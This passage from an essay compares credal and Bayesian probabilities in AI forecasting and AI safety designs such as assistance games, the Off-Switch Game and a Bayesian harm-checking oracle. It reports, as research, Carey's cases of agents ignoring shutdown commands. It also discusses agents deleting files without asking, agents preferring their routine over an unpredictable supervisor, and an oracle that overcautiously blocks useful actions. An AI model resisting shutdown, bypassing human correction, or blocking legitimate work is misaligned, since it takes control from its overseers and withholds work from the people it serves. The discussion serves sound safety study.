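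The detour is safer, but it also gives up almost a third of the expected reward. That is sensible if a crash is really much worse than the task's penalty of 8, but then the designer could correct the penalty. If the penalty were 32, an agent that knew the crash rate and simply maximised expected reward would take the detour.

Löhr and colleagues tested a credal classifier in a simulated hospital, where sending a patient with sepsis home carried a penalty of 20 and admitting a healthy patient to intensive care carried a penalty of 8. They left almost all the septic patients with unusual symptoms out of the training data. The average penalty in the worst cases was 10.2 for an ordinary classifier and 6.7 for the credal one. Sending everyone to intensive care would score 8 by this measure, so the ordinary classifier did worse than no classifier, and the credal one did better by 1.3. Sending everyone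 to intensive care would, however, have a much higher average penalty across all patients.

Löhr and colleagues see the same danger in their own method. If they make the credal set as wide as possible, the classifier gives every label the same probability whatever the image shows, which does well in the worst cases but is useless otherwise.

### How well plain probabilities do

The best AI forecasters report one probability for each event. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best programs with a team of ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. Individually, the professionals still had an edge, and four of the ten beat every program. In the second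 quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, which compares AI models with forecasters who have outstanding records. The forecaster Robert de Neufville changed his mind in August, having thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. One improvement he mentions in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is that the models now understand that probabilities add up to 100%.

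These results show that a program can deal with messy, one-off questions about politics and business without a non-additive calculus. Anyone who thinks such questions need intervals has to explain what the intervals would have improved. The results don't compare calculi, though, because the programs had to give single probabilities, and no proper score exists for comparing those with intervals. The questions also had answers that someone could check within months, so there was a record to learn from.

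Wilson's results also suggest that a few bad forecasters can distort a credal set. A team of all 274 programs did far worse than the ten best, losing to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. Averaging can at least dilute a bad forecast. The two most extreme programs would determine an interval running from the lowest forecast to the highest, and they are unlikely to be the best informed. González-García and colleagues acknowledge that a single badly calibrated network can distort their measure of uncertainty in the same way. Someone who builds a credal set from many opinions has to decide whose to leave out, which is a judgement about reliability much like a Bayesian's choice of weights.

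### Safety designs that start from a prior

Some proposals for safe AI are built on additive probabilities. In an assistance game, an agent and a person share the goal of giving the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is. The agent starts with a prior over the person's possible wishes and learns from what the person says and does. It has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn about its goal from being corrected.

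Suppose the agent could delete a batch of old files. This is worth +10 if nobody needs them and −20 if somebody does, and the agent gives "nobody needs them" a probability of p. Deleting the files at once has an expected value of

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

If the AI first asks a person who reliably knows whether deleting the files is harmless, it deletes them only when it is. If p is the probability that deletion is harmless, asking is worth 10p on average, which is 20(1 − p) more than deleting without asking. That difference is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses this kind of reasoning to show that an uncertain agent can have an incentive to let a person switch it off. The incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more confident and disappears when p reaches 1.

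A wrong prior can therefore remove the incentive to ask, even if the rest of the design is unchanged. In 2018, the AI researcher Ryan Carey gave examples in which programming errors in an agent's model of what people want led it to ignore a command to shut down, because it was still trying to do what people wanted but was sure it already knew what that was.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), use Bayesian probabilities to check another system's actions. Their method keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and tries to bound the probability of harm under the true one, without knowing which one is true. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, Bayesian updating never lowers its probability below δw, however much data comes in. The method can therefore find the highest probability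 of harm from a proposed action under any hypothesis still at or above δw, and block the action if that probability is too high.

For example, suppose w is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The program then has to consider every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.0005, and it will include the true one with at least 95% probability. But nobody knows w. If the designers thought it was 0.1, they would set the cutoff at 0.005, and the program would be guaranteed only a 50% probability of including the true hypothesis. If they gave the true hypothesis no probability at all, there would be no guarantee.

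This design combines elements from both sides of the dispute. Its prior and updating are additive, but it bases the final decision on the worst member of a set, as maximin does. The prior determines which hypotheses are plausible enough to be in that set, and the program doesn't average over them. Like maximin, it can be too cautious, because one far-fetched hypothesis just above the plausibility threshold is enough to block a useful action.

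### Should the agent act or ask?

Questions take up people's time, so suppose asking about the files reduces the payoff by 3. Asking is then worth 10p − 3, and the agent should ask if p is below 0.85. An agent with a precise credence of 0.895 deletes the files without asking, because deleting them is worth 6.85 and asking is worth 5.95.

Now suppose the agent knows only that p is between 0.8 and 0.99:

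| Probability that nobody needs the files | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.895 | 6.85 | 5.95 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 6.9 |

The maximin agent asks, because the lowest value of asking is 5 and the lowest value of acting is 4. Both options are at their worst when p is 0.8, so a Bayesian whose credence is 0.8, rather than the interval's midpoint of 0.895, would also ask. Asking in this case therefore doesn't require imprecise probability. If the lower end of the interval were 0.86, the maximin agent would delete the files, because deleting would guarantee 5.8 and asking only 5.6. The other two decision rules for credal sets, E-admissibility and maximality, permit either choice here, so the set alone doesn't make the agent ask.

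An agent that uses an interval can still be wrong about the files. If files like these are safe to delete only 70% of the time, acting is worth 1 on average and asking is worth 4. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.895 and a maximin agent with an interval from 0.9 to 0.99 would both wrongly delete the files without asking. They may not discover the mistake, because they may never hear which files somebody needed.

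Ambiguity can also make a maximin agent less willing to ask. Suppose acting at once has a known value of 2, while asking has an unknown value anywhere from 1 to 6 because the agent has never dealt with this person, who might give an excellent answer straight away or take all day to reply. A maximin agent compares the worst cases, 2 and 1, and acts without asking. A Bayesian agent would ask if it expected asking to be worth more than 2, such as the midpoint of 3.5. Because the maximin agent finds the person hard to predict, it passes up a possible gain of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

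This is the same behaviour that made a maximin agent willing to pay a witness to keep quiet. It is worrying in a system that people are supposed to be able to correct, because people are often among the least predictable parts of its environment, so a cautious agent might prefer its own routine to a new supervisor. Whether caution about ambiguity leads an agent to defer depends on whether it is less sure about the task or about the person. A designer who wants an agent to ask before deleting anything irreplaceable can make that a fixed rule, which works equally well whether the agent's beliefs are numbers or intervals, as long as the agent can recognise which files are irreplaceable.
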